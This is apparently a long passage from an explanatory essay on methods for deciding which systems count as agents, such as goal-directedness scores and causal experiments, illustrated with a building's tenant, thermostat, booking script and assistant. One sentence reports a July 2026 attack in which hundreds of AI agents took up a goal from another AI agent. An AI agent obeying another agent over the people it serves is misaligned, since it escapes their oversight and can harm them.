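They then made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to four, using an optimal policy each time. As the goal widened, the score against the actual reward went from 37.8 to 21.4, 16.8 and then 18.9. Success is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing a goal when many policies would achieve it. Against the best function found, the score stayed between about 32 and 35, because the optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares. A goal consisting of just those squares predicted the policy's behaviour better than the goal it was optimal for. A high score can therefore be good evidence that a system has some goal,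 even when the goal that best predicts its behaviour is the wrong one.

The network's search can also miss higher scores. With a one-square goal, the highest score it found was 34.3 on average, although the actual reward scores 37.8, so a score from this method is only a lower bound. MacDermott and colleagues add that the calculation may be intractable for large problems and requires running different policies in the environment. Recordings alone are therefore not enough to score a tenant. An AI would need a simulation of the building in which it could try out other things she might have done.

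The most important change for classifying agents is the baseline for judging how well a goal predicts behaviour. *Agents and Devices* used the best mechanical description available. The baseline here is a random guess, which is easy to distinguish from the behaviour of most machines.

### Measuring language models

Choosing the target variables becomes a serious problem for language models. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any policy without randomness is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions if the tester considers a wide enough range of goals. Scoring a language model on the text it produces would therefore reveal very little, so the target has to be something that the text brings about.

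*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) takes the goal from a task and distinguishes a model's capabilities from its use of them. Because a model may perform poorly only because it can't do the task, the study first tests it on subtasks to find out what it is capable of. It then measures how far the model uses those capabilities when the whole task requires information gathering, effort and carrying out a plan. For example, a model that stopped after one measurement, when it could have taken many to get an accurate estimate, would count as less goal-directed than one that took many, however capable it was. This is useful for finding out how fully a model uses its capabilities to do what people ask. It doesn't show whether a goal describes the model better than a mechanism does, because the tester supplies the goal.

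*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with probes of what a model represents internally. The behavioural tests change the environment in controlled ways and set tasks with several goals, including goals that matter only as steps towards others. The probes might help with the choice of variables, since what a system keeps track of is a clue to what it is aiming at. MacDermott and colleagues had already suggested this, but warned that methods for reading neural networks were still at an early stage. Probes can't provide one test for all five candidates, however, because a building's AI would have no comparable access to a tenant's brain or to an unrecorded meeting.

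### The five candidates

The two measures give different results for the thermostat. On one, it is about equally likely to be a device or an agent, because the two descriptions are about equally simple.

To calculate the thermostat's goal-directedness score, suppose the stairwell is too cold half the time and too warm the other half. Opening the valve when it is cold, or shutting it when it is warm, makes the stairwell comfortable, and the wrong setting leaves it cold or overheats it. If the target variable is whether the stairwell ends up comfortable, the thermostat scores the full 0.69, the same as a mouse that always gets the cheese. If the target is only whether the stairwell overheats, the same thermostat scores 0.35, because the goal of avoiding overheating predicts what the valve does on warm days but not on cold ones.

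Whether the booking script counts as an agent depends heavily on the list of goals. Suppose it requests slot seven on ten Sundays in a row, with all sixteen slots free each time. A device model like the one in the grid experiments, which learns by counting, gives that request a probability of 1/16 on the first Sunday, 2/17 on the second, and so on up to 10/25 on the tenth, for a product of about 1 in 3.3 million. An agent model with sixteen possible goals, one for each slot, gives the right goal a prior probability of 1/16. Averaging over ε divides this by 11, so the ten requests together have a probability of 1 in 176. With this list, the agent model predicts the requests better by a factor of about 19,000, and the script counts as an agent.

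Now suppose the only goal on the list is to get any laundry slot. Every slot meets that goal equally well, so the agent model gives each a probability of 1/16 every week, and gives the ten requests together a probability of 1 in 1.1 trillion. The comparison then favours classing the script as a device by about 340,000 to 1. We would learn little about the script from either figure. If we weighted descriptions by length instead, "request slot seven" and "wants slot seven" would get about equal weight, as the two descriptions of the thermostat did.

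The tenant's language-model assistant probably passes both tests. Like AlphaGo's network, it has no short mechanical description, and assuming that it is trying to do what she asked predicts much of its behaviour. The tester has to include her request among the target variables, as MacDermott and colleagues note for any system that takes its goal from an instruction. Otherwise the assistant could look aimless when it books an early slot on Monday and a late one on Tuesday, even if she asked for those times.

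The tenants' association can also be quite predictable. Dennett applies the intentional stance to the dealings of a president and his Cabinet, and assuming that the association's committee wants to keep the repair fund solvent may predict most of its votes. But the association makes few decisions, which limits its score. One yes-or-no vote a month can score at most 8.3 in a year, while the script, which chooses among sixteen slots every week, can score 144. Dividing each score by its maximum would remove the script's advantage, but would give the script and the thermostat perfect scores. Neither method includes the most obvious rival description of the association, that each of its members has goals and the association has none of its own.

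The tenant passes if the model allows for her many goals and changes of mind, but she won't necessarily score higher than the machines. She may choose a slot based on her shifts at work, the weather and a neighbour she'd like to avoid, and if the tester hasn't thought of these, her choices will look partly random. Someone who is ill or confused may be even less predictable. If the building AI counted only systems above some level of goal-directedness, it might exclude the tenant but still count the script.

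Finally, suppose she also wants slot seven every Sunday and books it herself for ten weeks. Her requests are identical to the script's, so any score that uses only those requests must rate the two equally. If the washing machines broke down and she heard about it, she would stop booking, but the script would carry on. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score can miss such differences because it covers only the conditions a system normally meets. They suggest measuring what happens when someone changes those conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do.

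## Can agents be found by experiments on cause and effect?

An experiment can distinguish the tenant from the booking script even when their past requests are identical. If the caretaker sent everyone a notice that a request for slot seven now books a machine at dawn on Tuesday, the tenant would request a different number, while the script would keep requesting seven. Kenton and colleagues use this difference to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world.

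The idea behind the definition is that an agent acts for reasons. A firm charges a price because it expects that price to bring the most profit, so it would charge a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock that happens to fit a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A system with only two possible actions is no harder to classify than one with a thousand, because a choice between two actions can also change.

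This test also avoids a fault of the empowerment threshold, which would drop a tenant from the list of agents when her door jams. The test depends on how she would act if her actions had other effects, for instance if the handle worked again, so being locked in doesn't change whether she counts as an agent.

### The mouse on the ice

In Kenton and colleagues' simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row of three squares and can go left or right. The squares are icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left. The mouse chooses without knowing which square has the cheese.

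If it goes right, it finds the cheese either by keeping its footing when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when the cheese is on the left:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Going left succeeds the other 30 per cent of the time, so the mouse should go right. The experimenter can change the ice, how the cheese is placed, or both.

| Chance of keeping its footing | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success going right | Success going left |
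|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that knows about the changes goes right in the first and last cases and left in the other two. In the third case, the cheese is still usually on the right, but the ice now usually carries the mouse the wrong way, so it does best by setting off to the left. This case is the most informative because a mouse that always ran towards the usual place for cheese would get it wrong.

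The example has three ordinary variables, which Kenton and colleagues call object-level variables: the direction the mouse chooses, the square where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism, which sets how it responds to its causes. The mechanism for the direction is the mouse's policy, the mechanism for the final square is the slipperiness of the ice, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is the rule for placing the cheese.

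Causal models usually assume that mechanisms don't affect one another. For example, moving a weather station up a mountain changes its temperature readings but not the physical law that relates height to temperature. The mouse breaks this assumption because its policy changes when the ice or the placement of the cheese changes. Kenton and colleagues search for agents by looking for this kind of dependence between mechanisms.

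The experimenter can intervene on an object-level variable or on a mechanism. Picking up the mouse and putting it in the left square is an object-level intervention. It comes after the mouse has settled on a policy, so it can't reveal whether the policy would adapt. Making the ice more slippery on every trial is an intervention on a mechanism, and the mouse can learn about it from experience. The experimenter then waits until the mouse has stopped learning and watches many more trials (strictly, infinitely many) to work out its new policy.

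### Drawing the graph and reading off the agents

The procedure has two steps. In the first, the experimenter draws a graph of which variables directly affect which others. To test whether X directly affects Y, the experimenter varies X while holding every other variable fixed, including mechanisms, and draws an arrow from X to Y if Y changes. The mouse example has six variables, counting mechanisms, so there are 30 ordered pairs to check.

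The experimenter would find arrows to the mouse's policy from both the slipperiness of the ice and the placement of the cheese. But the mouse responds to the ice only because the square where it ends up affects whether it eats. The experimenter can cut that connection, for example by handing out cheese by lottery wherever the mouse ends up, and the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice. The same test has no connection to cut for getting the cheese, which affects nothing else in the model, so the arrow from the cheese's placement remains.

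An arrow that remains after this kind of cut is called terminal if it also passes a second check. For this check, the experimenter removes all the effects of the mouse's choice, for example by carrying the mouse to a random square whichever way it sets off. If the mouse still changed its policy whenever the cheese's placement changed, it would be doing so for some reason other than the effects of its choices, and the arrow would not be terminal.

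In the second step, the experimenter uses the graph to identify the agents. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake, if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities linked by terminal arrows, directly or through other decisions and utilities, belong to the same agent. In the example, the direction is a decision, the cheese is a utility, the final square is neither, and there is one agent. If one event merely causes the next, as when rain wets a path and the wet path freezes, there are no terminal arrows and no agents.

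Unlike the goal-directedness score, this procedure doesn't need a list of candidate goals, since it finds both that the mouse wants something and what it wants. It does need a list of variables, and its results can depend on which ones are included.

### Thermostats, trained policies and their makers

If the stairwell heater is rewired to cool, the thermostat will still turn it on when the night is cold, and will keep it on as the stairwell gets colder. By this test, the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have designed it differently if they had known it would control a cooler, so Kenton and colleagues say that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

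Kenton and colleagues reach the same two conclusions about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from trial and reward. While the program is learning, later choices depend on earlier rewards, and its policy can adapt. Once the developers freeze the policy, it generally behaves as before, even if its actions start to have different effects. The frozen policy is therefore not usually an agent, but the training process is, because training in the changed world would have produced a different policy. They consider it an important insight that simple systems get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

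That seems right as an account of where the thermostat's goal comes from, but it is less useful for deciding whom an AI should empower. Nobody can rerun the design of a thermostat that has been on the wall for thirty years, so our belief that its makers would have designed it differently rests on what we know about engineers. The same reasoning applies to nearly every manufactured object. If doors opened differently, handles would have another shape, so a door handle and its makers also form an agent. The building AI learns only that the makers, who are somewhere else, are agents.

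### Assistants that adapt without retraining

The tenant's language-model assistant is harder to classify. Suppose its developers froze the model after training. If the assistant then receives a message saying that the booking system's "reserve" command now cancels reservations, it will probably stop using that command, although nobody has retrained it.

Kenton and colleagues say that humans are easy to test because we can tell them in ordinary language what has changed. If that is a fair way to inform the tenant, it should be fair for her assistant too. One could object that the assistant's policy hasn't changed, since it was always a rule for turning text into actions and has only received different text. But the same argument would disqualify the tenant, who read the caretaker's notice and also responded to new information in much the way she always would have.

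*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) makes this reading explicit. It starts from the same idea of agency but studies systems that adapt without retraining and receive a description of the change as an input. Its example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment. She can't experiment on the patients, so she has to work out how to judge their risks now from what she knows of the treatment and its side effects.

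On this reading, a frozen model can be an agent, but perhaps a thermostat with a seasonal switch can be one too. Some heating systems can also cool, and setting the switch to "cool" signals to the thermostat that the system now cools instead of heats. The thermostat then reverses its rule, but it has adapted to only one change, which its makers foresaw. The definition could exclude it by requiring adaptation to many different changes.

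Richens and Everitt prove that a system that does well across a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its surroundings. A competent doctor must have a good model of this kind, while a thermostat with a seasonal switch has none. To prove this, they find the points at which the system's best choice switches from one option to another as the changes vary, because the probabilities behind the choice can be calculated from those points. If the system always chooses perfectly, the recovered model is exact. Otherwise, the model's error grows in proportion to the system's shortfall from perfect choice, as long as the shortfall is small.

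The theorem covers only tasks in which the choice doesn't alter the conditions that determine its success, so it applies to sorting patients by risk but not to calling a lift. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to actions that do alter the world, but they have not proved it.

A year later, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for systems that do act on their surroundings. They consider a system that can pursue many goals, including goals made up of several steps. An experimenter gives it a choice between two goals that it can't pursue together and notes which one it goes for. A competent system goes for the one it is more likely to achieve, so enough of these choices reveal how likely each action is to have each result. The estimate of any such probability P is off by at most

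√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the greatest number of steps in the goals it can handle and δ measures how far its success rate falls short of the best possible. Take a mouse that can pursue goals of up to 51 steps on the ice, where P, the chance of slipping, is 0.25. If its success rate is the best possible, an observer can recover P to within 0.09. If the mouse succeeds only half as often as it could, the margin is 0.12. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to cases where the system sees only part of its surroundings and where chance plays a role.

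A system with such a model may still fail the test of Kenton and colleagues. The 2025 proof assumes that the rules of the environment stay the same, and a frozen policy could contain an accurate model of how a lift works but go on pressing the same buttons after an engineer had rewired them. These results also don't show that every system that passes the test has such a model. Richens and colleagues prove that systems that optimise only for the immediate result of their next action need not have a model that anyone could recover from their choices.

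The evidence on whether current language models would pass is indirect. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a language-model agent coped well when the experimenters transformed its environment without making the task harder, but it was swayed by goal-like cues that had nothing to do with the task. Neither finding shows what the agent would do if one of its actions began to have a different effect and it was told about the change. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, notes that in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, hundreds of AI agents took up a goal that came from another AI agent, not a human. This suggests that what such systems pursue can depend heavily on the messages they receive, which makes "frozen" a poor description of their behaviour.

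### What the proof assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds exactly the right decisions, utilities and agents if five assumptions hold:

1. Every agent has a decision that leads to something it wants, and each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to one agent only.
2. After any change to the mechanisms, every agent makes the best possible response, given what the others are doing.
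3. An agent with several equally good policies always picks among them in the same order, so it never switches for no reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows coming in.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way whatever, and can do so with the agents' knowledge.

They describe all but the first as fairly benign, but the second is surely false for people. Suppose the chance that the cheese is on the right falls from 90 to 45 per cent. Going right would then succeed 47.5 per cent of the time and going left 52.5 per cent, so the best response is to switch to the left. Many people would not bother to switch for five percentage points, or would not notice the difference. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, allow for this by assuming that an agent rejects an option only if another is better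 by more than some margin. With a margin of ten points, a person who keeps going right is behaving as the theory predicts, but an experimenter who assumed best response would see no adaptation.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* found that most of the models it tested in 2025 did not make full use of their abilities when pursuing a task.

The assumption becomes harder to satisfy when several agents share a space, because each one's best response depends on the others. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes two mice in a grid with one piece of cheese. If the first mouse heads away from the cheese, the second has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The paper discusses a method for solving such problems, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A block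 of flats has many more than two residents, and it isn't plausible that they solve this calculation every time they book the laundry.

The procedure can find decisions under weaker conditions than the full theorem requires. Kenton and colleagues say that it will detect any decision if the variables include something the agent cares about enough to shape its behaviour, and if the experimenter can make changes that alter the agent's best policy and that the agent can respond to. An ordinary, inattentive person can therefore still count as an agent if the change is large enough and she knows about it. Under these weaker conditions, however, the procedure may also mark some things as decisions that are not.

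The opposite error, mistaking a person for a device, seems more worrying because it affects people who adapt badly. A tenant who is ill, exhausted or resigned to things going wrong may carry on as before. Another may do so because she has no better option. If the lift breaks and she can't use the stairs, her best policy is still to wait for the lift, and an observer who expected her behaviour to change would wrongly take her for a device.

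The remaining assumptions cause less trouble. A tenant who doesn't mind which lift she takes may switch lifts on a whim, which violates the third assumption, though repeated trials would probably reveal the switching. The fifth can't be met if we take it literally, because no landlord can make the corridor depend on a door handle in any way he likes.

### One utility, one agent

Breaking the first assumption produces the result that matters most for an AI that serves people. Kenton and colleagues test their procedure on an assistance game, a standard model of a helpful robot. A human and a robot make two decisions each. Only the human knows what she wants, but the robot watches her. All four decisions affect a single utility, which they share because the robot is there to help her get what she wants.

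Kenton and colleagues believe that the first step of the procedure produces a correct graph of mechanisms. The second step then assigns all four decisions to one agent, because terminal arrows run from the same utility to each decision and the step groups linked decisions together. The human and the robot have different bodies, information and actions, but they are a single agent in the final graph.

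Uncomfortably, this procedure has the most trouble telling an assistant from its user when the assistant is working exactly as intended. The procedure can't separate the robot from the user because the robot shares her goal completely. If the robot also wanted something else, it could have a utility of its own, which might be enough to keep it separate.

The merger would distort any sum of empowerment. Suppose the tenant can choose among four rooms, which is 2 bits, and her assistant can choose among eight settings for the shared heating, which is 3 bits. If the choices are independent and every combination leads to a distinguishable result, the merged agent has 5 bits. If the assistant had sixteen settings instead, the merged agent would have 6 bits, though the tenant would still have the same four rooms.

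The building AI might not be merged with her, because their utilities aren't exactly the same. Its objective rewards it for the options she has, whereas she cares about what she does with them. Her personal assistant, which tries to carry out her wishes, is closer to the robot in the game. The procedure can also merge people. If two parents in the model care only about whether the baby sleeps, it returns them as a single agent.

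Kenton and colleagues suggest that it might be possible to fix this by checking whether decision rules depend on each other in a circle. In an assistance game, the best way for the human to signal what she wants depends on how the robot will interpret her, and the robot's best interpretation depends on how she signals. A circle like that might show that there are two agents, but they haven't shown that this approach works.

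When the first assumption fails, the procedure can also miss an agent. Kenton and colleagues describe two agents, one of whom has no direct influence on the outcome she wants. Suppose she waters a neighbour's plants while he is away, only because he lends his parking space to people with a record of being helpful. Watering the plants affects his welfare, and lending the space affects hers. But in the model no arrow leads from this particular watering to the parking space, because he responds to her general habits and doesn't see what she does today. The procedure identifies him as an agent but misses her, treating her watering as chance, and it could make the same mistake with a good deal of neighbourly behaviour.

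### Experimenting on tenants

Kenton and colleagues intend their experiments to work on real systems or as thought experiments, and note that experiments are easy to run in software. In a building where people live, the first difficulty is making sure the residents know about each change. Repeated experience doesn't guarantee that they will. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes a people who pray every morning because they believe a goddess would otherwise stop the sun from rising. They have never missed a day, and the sun has always risen, so nothing they see could correct their belief.

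The same thing can happen with a lift. If the landlord disconnects the button that closes the doors, and the doors close by themselves after a few seconds, a tenant may keep pressing the button for years. She has failed to adapt to a change in what her action does, but only because she doesn't know about it. A notice explaining the change would solve this. Bellot and colleagues prove that if an agent knows only that something has changed, and not how, we can't use its past behaviour to rule out any of its possible responses. A sign saying "the lift now works differently" is therefore a poor experiment, because whatever she does next could be reasonable.

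The number of experiments is also a problem. A small model of the building with ten object-level variables has twenty variables once we include the mechanisms, which makes 380 ordered pairs. If each variable has only two settings, checking every pair under every combination of the other eighteen takes up to 380 × 2¹⁸, or about 100 million, comparisons. Kenton and colleagues point out that more efficient methods exist, though they usually require further assumptions. Even a few hundred comparisons would take a long time if the tenants had to get used to each change before we made the next.

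The worst difficulty is that some of the experiments disempower people. To check that an arrow is terminal, the experimenter has to remove every effect of the tenant's choice. While those effects are removed, what happens doesn't depend on what she does, so the capacity of her channel is zero. An AI would therefore have to take away her empowerment temporarily to run the full test of whether it should count.

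If the AI relied on its records instead, it might not learn enough, as an example from Bellot and colleagues shows. A medical AI chooses between two treatments, and its observers know exactly how often each treatment succeeds at each level of blood pressure. They want to know which it would choose for patients whose blood pressure another drug has fixed at one level. Two models of the world fit all the data. In one, the first treatment would succeed for 20 per cent of these patients and the second for 80 per cent. In the other, the figures are 80 and 40 per cent. The AI's choice depends on which model it believes, and the observers can't tell that from the records.

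The limits are sometimes less severe. Records are more informative when the new situation was already common in the old data, and records from several environments narrow the possibilities further. A building provides some of this variety without an experiment. Lifts break down, the caretaker changes the locks, the laundry closes for repairs, and people find other ways to do what they wanted. An AI that watched such episodes for a few years would have decent evidence about most residents, though less about new ones.

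### What the test does with the five

The tenant passes if the notice is clear and the change gives her a reason to act differently. She still counts as an agent if someone can overrule her. In another of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a human can override a system's decisions, and the procedure still classifies it as an agent because the agent's policy takes the overriding into account. A tenant who books early because her landlord sometimes cancels late bookings is also taking overriding into account.

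The thermostat and the script both fail. Requesting the next slot when the first is taken is part of the script's fixed rule, so it doesn't show that the script adapts. If requests began to cancel bookings instead of making them, the script would still send one every Sunday at midnight and cancel a booking each time. The script and its author together pass only while the author still maintains the script. If he moved out last year, no one is left to rewrite it when the effect of a request changes.

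Her language-model assistant probably passes if describing the change to it counts as informing it. It is the easiest of the five to experiment on, since its developers can run copies of it in a simulated building without locking anyone out. These experiments would show whether it adapts when "reserve" starts to mean "cancel", and how wide a range of changes it can adapt to. They would not settle whether the assistant is a separate agent from her, because the procedure is more likely to merge the two when the assistant serves her well.

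The tenants' association can adapt as well. If the landlord announced that he would ignore its votes on the house rules, it might stop holding them and spend its repair fund on a lawyer. The test doesn't require a single person to do all the adapting, but it would be slow, since an association that meets monthly provides twelve observations a year. The result also depends on which variables the model includes. If there is a single variable for the association's vote, the procedure attributes the decision to the association. If each member's vote has its own variable, the procedure finds one agent when the members all want the same outcome and may find several when they don't.

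## Does the answer depend on who is describing the system?

The answer depends to a large extent on who is describing the system. The tests in the last two sections gave a result only after someone had listed the possible goals or chosen the variables, and a different choice sometimes reversed it. Those choices, together with where to draw the system's boundary and how much detail to include, make up a frame. Some researchers argue that a system is an agent only relative to a frame. There are good general reasons to reject the most trivial frames, but nobody has shown that those reasons leave only one.

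### Goals that fit anything

The booking script requests slot seven every Sunday. If someone describes it as valuing all slots equally, its behaviour is optimal, because no other slot would be better. But a script that requested slot twelve, or picked slots at random, would also be optimal under that description, since a utility function that values all outcomes equally makes every behaviour optimal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) traces this result to work from around 2000 on inferring goals from behaviour.

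Someone else might say that the script has the goal of sending exactly the requests it sends. Under that description, its behaviour is the only optimal one. In Abel and colleagues' examples, we could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, and that a rock has the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock.

If an agent is anything whose behaviour is optimal for some goal, then everything is an agent. Any behaviour is optimal under a flat utility function, which values all outcomes equally and so can't be used to predict what a system will do. Any behaviour is also optimal for a goal tailored to it, but that goal predicts the behaviour perfectly only because someone copied the behaviour into it.

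### Treating a machine as if it had beliefs

One response is to work out what it takes to treat a system as an agent, while leaving open whether it really is one. This is called "as-if" agency. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start with a machine whose internal states the observer knows. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the state of the world is hidden. The decision-maker has to infer that state from sensor readings, and her rewards depend on both the state and her actions.

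The observer tries to match each internal state of the machine to a belief, meaning a set of probabilities for the hidden state. Whenever a sensor reading moves the machine into a new state, the belief matched to that state must be the one that Bayes' rule gives. In every state, the machine's output must also be the best action for someone with the matching belief.

A basement leak detector might have only a sensor, a counter and a valve. Every hour, the counter goes up by one if the sensor reads "wet" and down by one if it reads "dry". The valve shuts off the water whenever the counter is at 2 or more. If the sensor is right 80 per cent of the time, each "wet" reading multiplies the odds of a leak by 0.8/0.2, or 4. If the counter starts at zero with even odds, a count of n therefore means the odds of a leak are 4ⁿ to 1. The probability of a leak is 80 per cent at a count of 1 and 94 per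 cent at 2. If an unnecessary hour without water is nine times as bad as an hour's leak, the water should go off when the probability passes 90 per cent, so shutting the valve at 2 is the best policy.

But we could also suppose that the sensor is right only 60 per cent of the time. A count of 1 then represents a probability of 60 per cent, and a count of 2 represents 69 per cent. Shutting the valve at 2 is best if an unnecessary hour without water is twice as bad as an hour's leak. The two interpretations attribute different beliefs and priorities to the same counter, and both meet the conditions.

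Biehl and Virgo require the attributed beliefs to be consistent, but not correct, so both interpretations would still hold if there were no pipe near the sensor. Even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which it acts on an imaginary world. Biehl and Virgo use the word "agent" for a machine together with an interpretation, so the counter alone is not an agent.

Their conditions require exact Bayesian updating, which few tenants do, and knowledge of internal states, which nobody has for a tenant. Yet any machine that works without randomness can meet them trivially. The observer imagines a hidden world that copies the machine's circuit step by step, supposes that the machine is always certain of that world's state, and rewards it for whatever it does.

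### What the theorems show

McGregor and colleagues ignore internal states and consider only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. They assume the observer knows what the system would do after any sequence of inputs. The observer then invents an environment for the system, with a signal for success, and asks whether the system's behaviour gives it the highest possible chance of succeeding at least once. This environment represents what the system believes and what it wants.

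They prove that a behaviour is the only optimal one in some invented environment if and only if it contains no randomness. A random behaviour is a mixture of deterministic ones, so if it is optimal, each of those is optimal too, and it can't be the only one. For any behaviour without randomness, they build an environment in which the system loses all chance of success as soon as it does anything else. Here a belief about the environment is tailored to the behaviour, as the goal was earlier.

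By this standard, the thermostat and the script do better than the tenant if some of her choices are really random, because a goal can fully specify what they do but not what she does. Whether her language-model assistant meets the standard depends on how the observer describes it. Such programs usually use a random number generator to pick their words. A goal can specify the assistant's behaviour if the observer counts the generator's numbers among its inputs, since its behaviour is then deterministic, but not if the observer treats them as noise inside the assistant.

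McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) write in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that whether randomness counts against a system depends on the limits the observer assumes it has. Suppose a driver has to leave the motorway at the second of two identical exits and can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off, he leaves too early, and if he never does, he misses both. Turning off with probability one half at each exit succeeds one time in four, which is better than any other rule that needs no memory. An observer who assumes the driver has no memory should therefore count his randomness in his favour, though it would count against him if the observer assumed a perfect memory.

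It is no easier to tell what a system believes. Suppose a man posts an urgent letter, and nine in ten letters arrive. If this one has arrived, another letter would also get through. If it hasn't, postal workers are on strike and only a phone call will work. When he phones, we could say he is 90 per cent sure the letter arrived and is calling in case it didn't, since a second message would gain him nothing if the first got through. Or we could say he is certain it didn't arrive. McGregor and colleagues prove that both kinds of interpretation are always available for a system that behaves optimally, if the observer assumes no limits on its abilities.

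Orseau and colleagues assumed that an observer already has one well-defined class of agents and another of devices, and compared how well each predicts a system's behaviour. In the second paper, McGregor and colleagues doubt that agents and non-agents can in principle be told apart this way, since every deterministic behaviour belongs to both classes. They regard the goal and the mechanism as two explanations of the same behaviour rather than competing hypotheses.

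The theorem only partly supports this doubt. It allows the observer to attribute any beliefs to the system, however implausible. McGregor and colleagues say that such attributions will rarely if ever be fruitful, and that their framework doesn't yet provide a way to tell which interpretations are better than others. Their result rules out a test for agency based only on whether some goal fits, but a test could still measure how well the goal fits, using a standard from outside the theorem.

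### The thermometer and its blueprint

Experiments on cause and effect can test whether a system adapts, but they may not provide that standard. Kenton and colleagues accept that what their procedure labels a decision or a utility depends on which variables are in the model. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, somebody builds the thermometer from it, and the thermometer gives correct or incorrect readings. Three modellers apply the same procedure to different sets of variables.

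| Variables in the model | Labelled a decision | Labelled a utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

When the model includes the temperature scale, the blueprint and the thermometer, the blueprint is labelled a decision because the designer draws a different one if the scale changes. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the model shows only that the thermometer changes with the scale, so the procedure labels the thermometer a decision. In general, if a utility is missing from the model, its causes are labelled utilities instead, and if a decision is missing, its effects are labelled decisions.

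Kenton and colleagues do not call any of these results unreasonable, and all three reflect the work of one designer. But the number of agents can change too. A fourth modeller who recorded only the thermometer would have no arrows to draw and would find no agents. In another of their examples, a learning program has a critic that predicts rewards and an actor that acts on those predictions. A detailed model of the program contains two agents, while a coarser model, which they also consider accurate, contains one.

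Their advice on choosing variables removes some of this freedom. The modeller should know how to measure and change each variable, its values should cover every possibility without overlapping, and no value of one variable should rule out a value of another. These requirements exclude muddled models, but all the thermometer models could satisfy them. Their advice also includes choosing variables that represent what the modeller is concerned with, so the result depends on those concerns.

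### The general argument

Abel and colleagues argue that the answer unavoidably depends on who is describing the system. They start from a common definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. To check each condition, they say, an observer must make a choice that the system itself doesn't settle: where to draw the boundary, which causal variables to use, what makes a goal meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

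The last of these choices made the frozen assistant hard to classify in the causal test. Abel and colleagues argue that many systems are adaptive under at least one frame and not adaptive under another.

Abel and colleagues describe the choice of frame as arbitrary, which goes further than their premises support. Their argument shows that every test of agency needs some prior commitment, but not that all commitments are equally good. Whether something counts as a hill or a mountain also depends on where someone draws the line, but no sensible line makes Everest a hill. Likewise, a frame on which nothing counts as adaptive would be useless for telling systems apart. Abel and colleagues argue philosophically, without a formal proof, and leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible.

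### Can simplicity and prediction settle it?

Two such principles are that a good description is short and that it predicts well. Neither is enough alone, because the flat utility function is about as short as a goal can be and the tailored goal predicts as well as a goal can. Together, they count against both. The script's choice among sixteen slots takes 4 bits a week to record, or 40 bits over ten Sundays. A description saves space only if it takes fewer bits to state than it predicts. The table leaves out the bits needed to explain what "wants" or "always" means.

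| Description of the script | Bits to state it | Bits it fails to predict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All slots are worth the same to it | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| It wants to send exactly these ten requests | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| It wants slot seven | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| It always requests slot seven | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Neither empty description is shorter than the bare record, which answers the objection that agency is just a matter of what an observer chooses to say. But the last two descriptions are equally short, even though one classes the script as an agent and the other as a device.

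The length that the table left out breaks the tie, and it depends on the language of description. In a programming language with a built-in command for pursuing goals, "it wants slot seven" takes one line. In another language, the same description has to include the whole planning procedure. The length of the shortest description can differ between two general-purpose languages by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator, and enough evidence usually outweighs that difference. Here it can't, because the two descriptions predict the same requests no matter how many Sundays we observe.

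The value of a prediction also depends on what the observer already knows. The caretaker has never seen the script's code, so "it wants to get the laundry done" helps him understand why the script requests slot eight when slot seven is taken. The programmer who wrote the script's few lines learns nothing from that description, though it predicts the script's behavior equally well for both of them.

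Someone could instead fix a frame in advance for a stated purpose. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) does this for people who build software. Its "deliberately restrictive" working definition requires a system to generate its course of action while running, in pursuit of a goal. This excludes a robot on a predefined path but includes a system that keeps track of earlier conversations, chooses its actions as it goes to meet a user's objectives, and adapts to feedback. The tenant's assistant would therefore count as an agent, and the booking script probably wouldn't.

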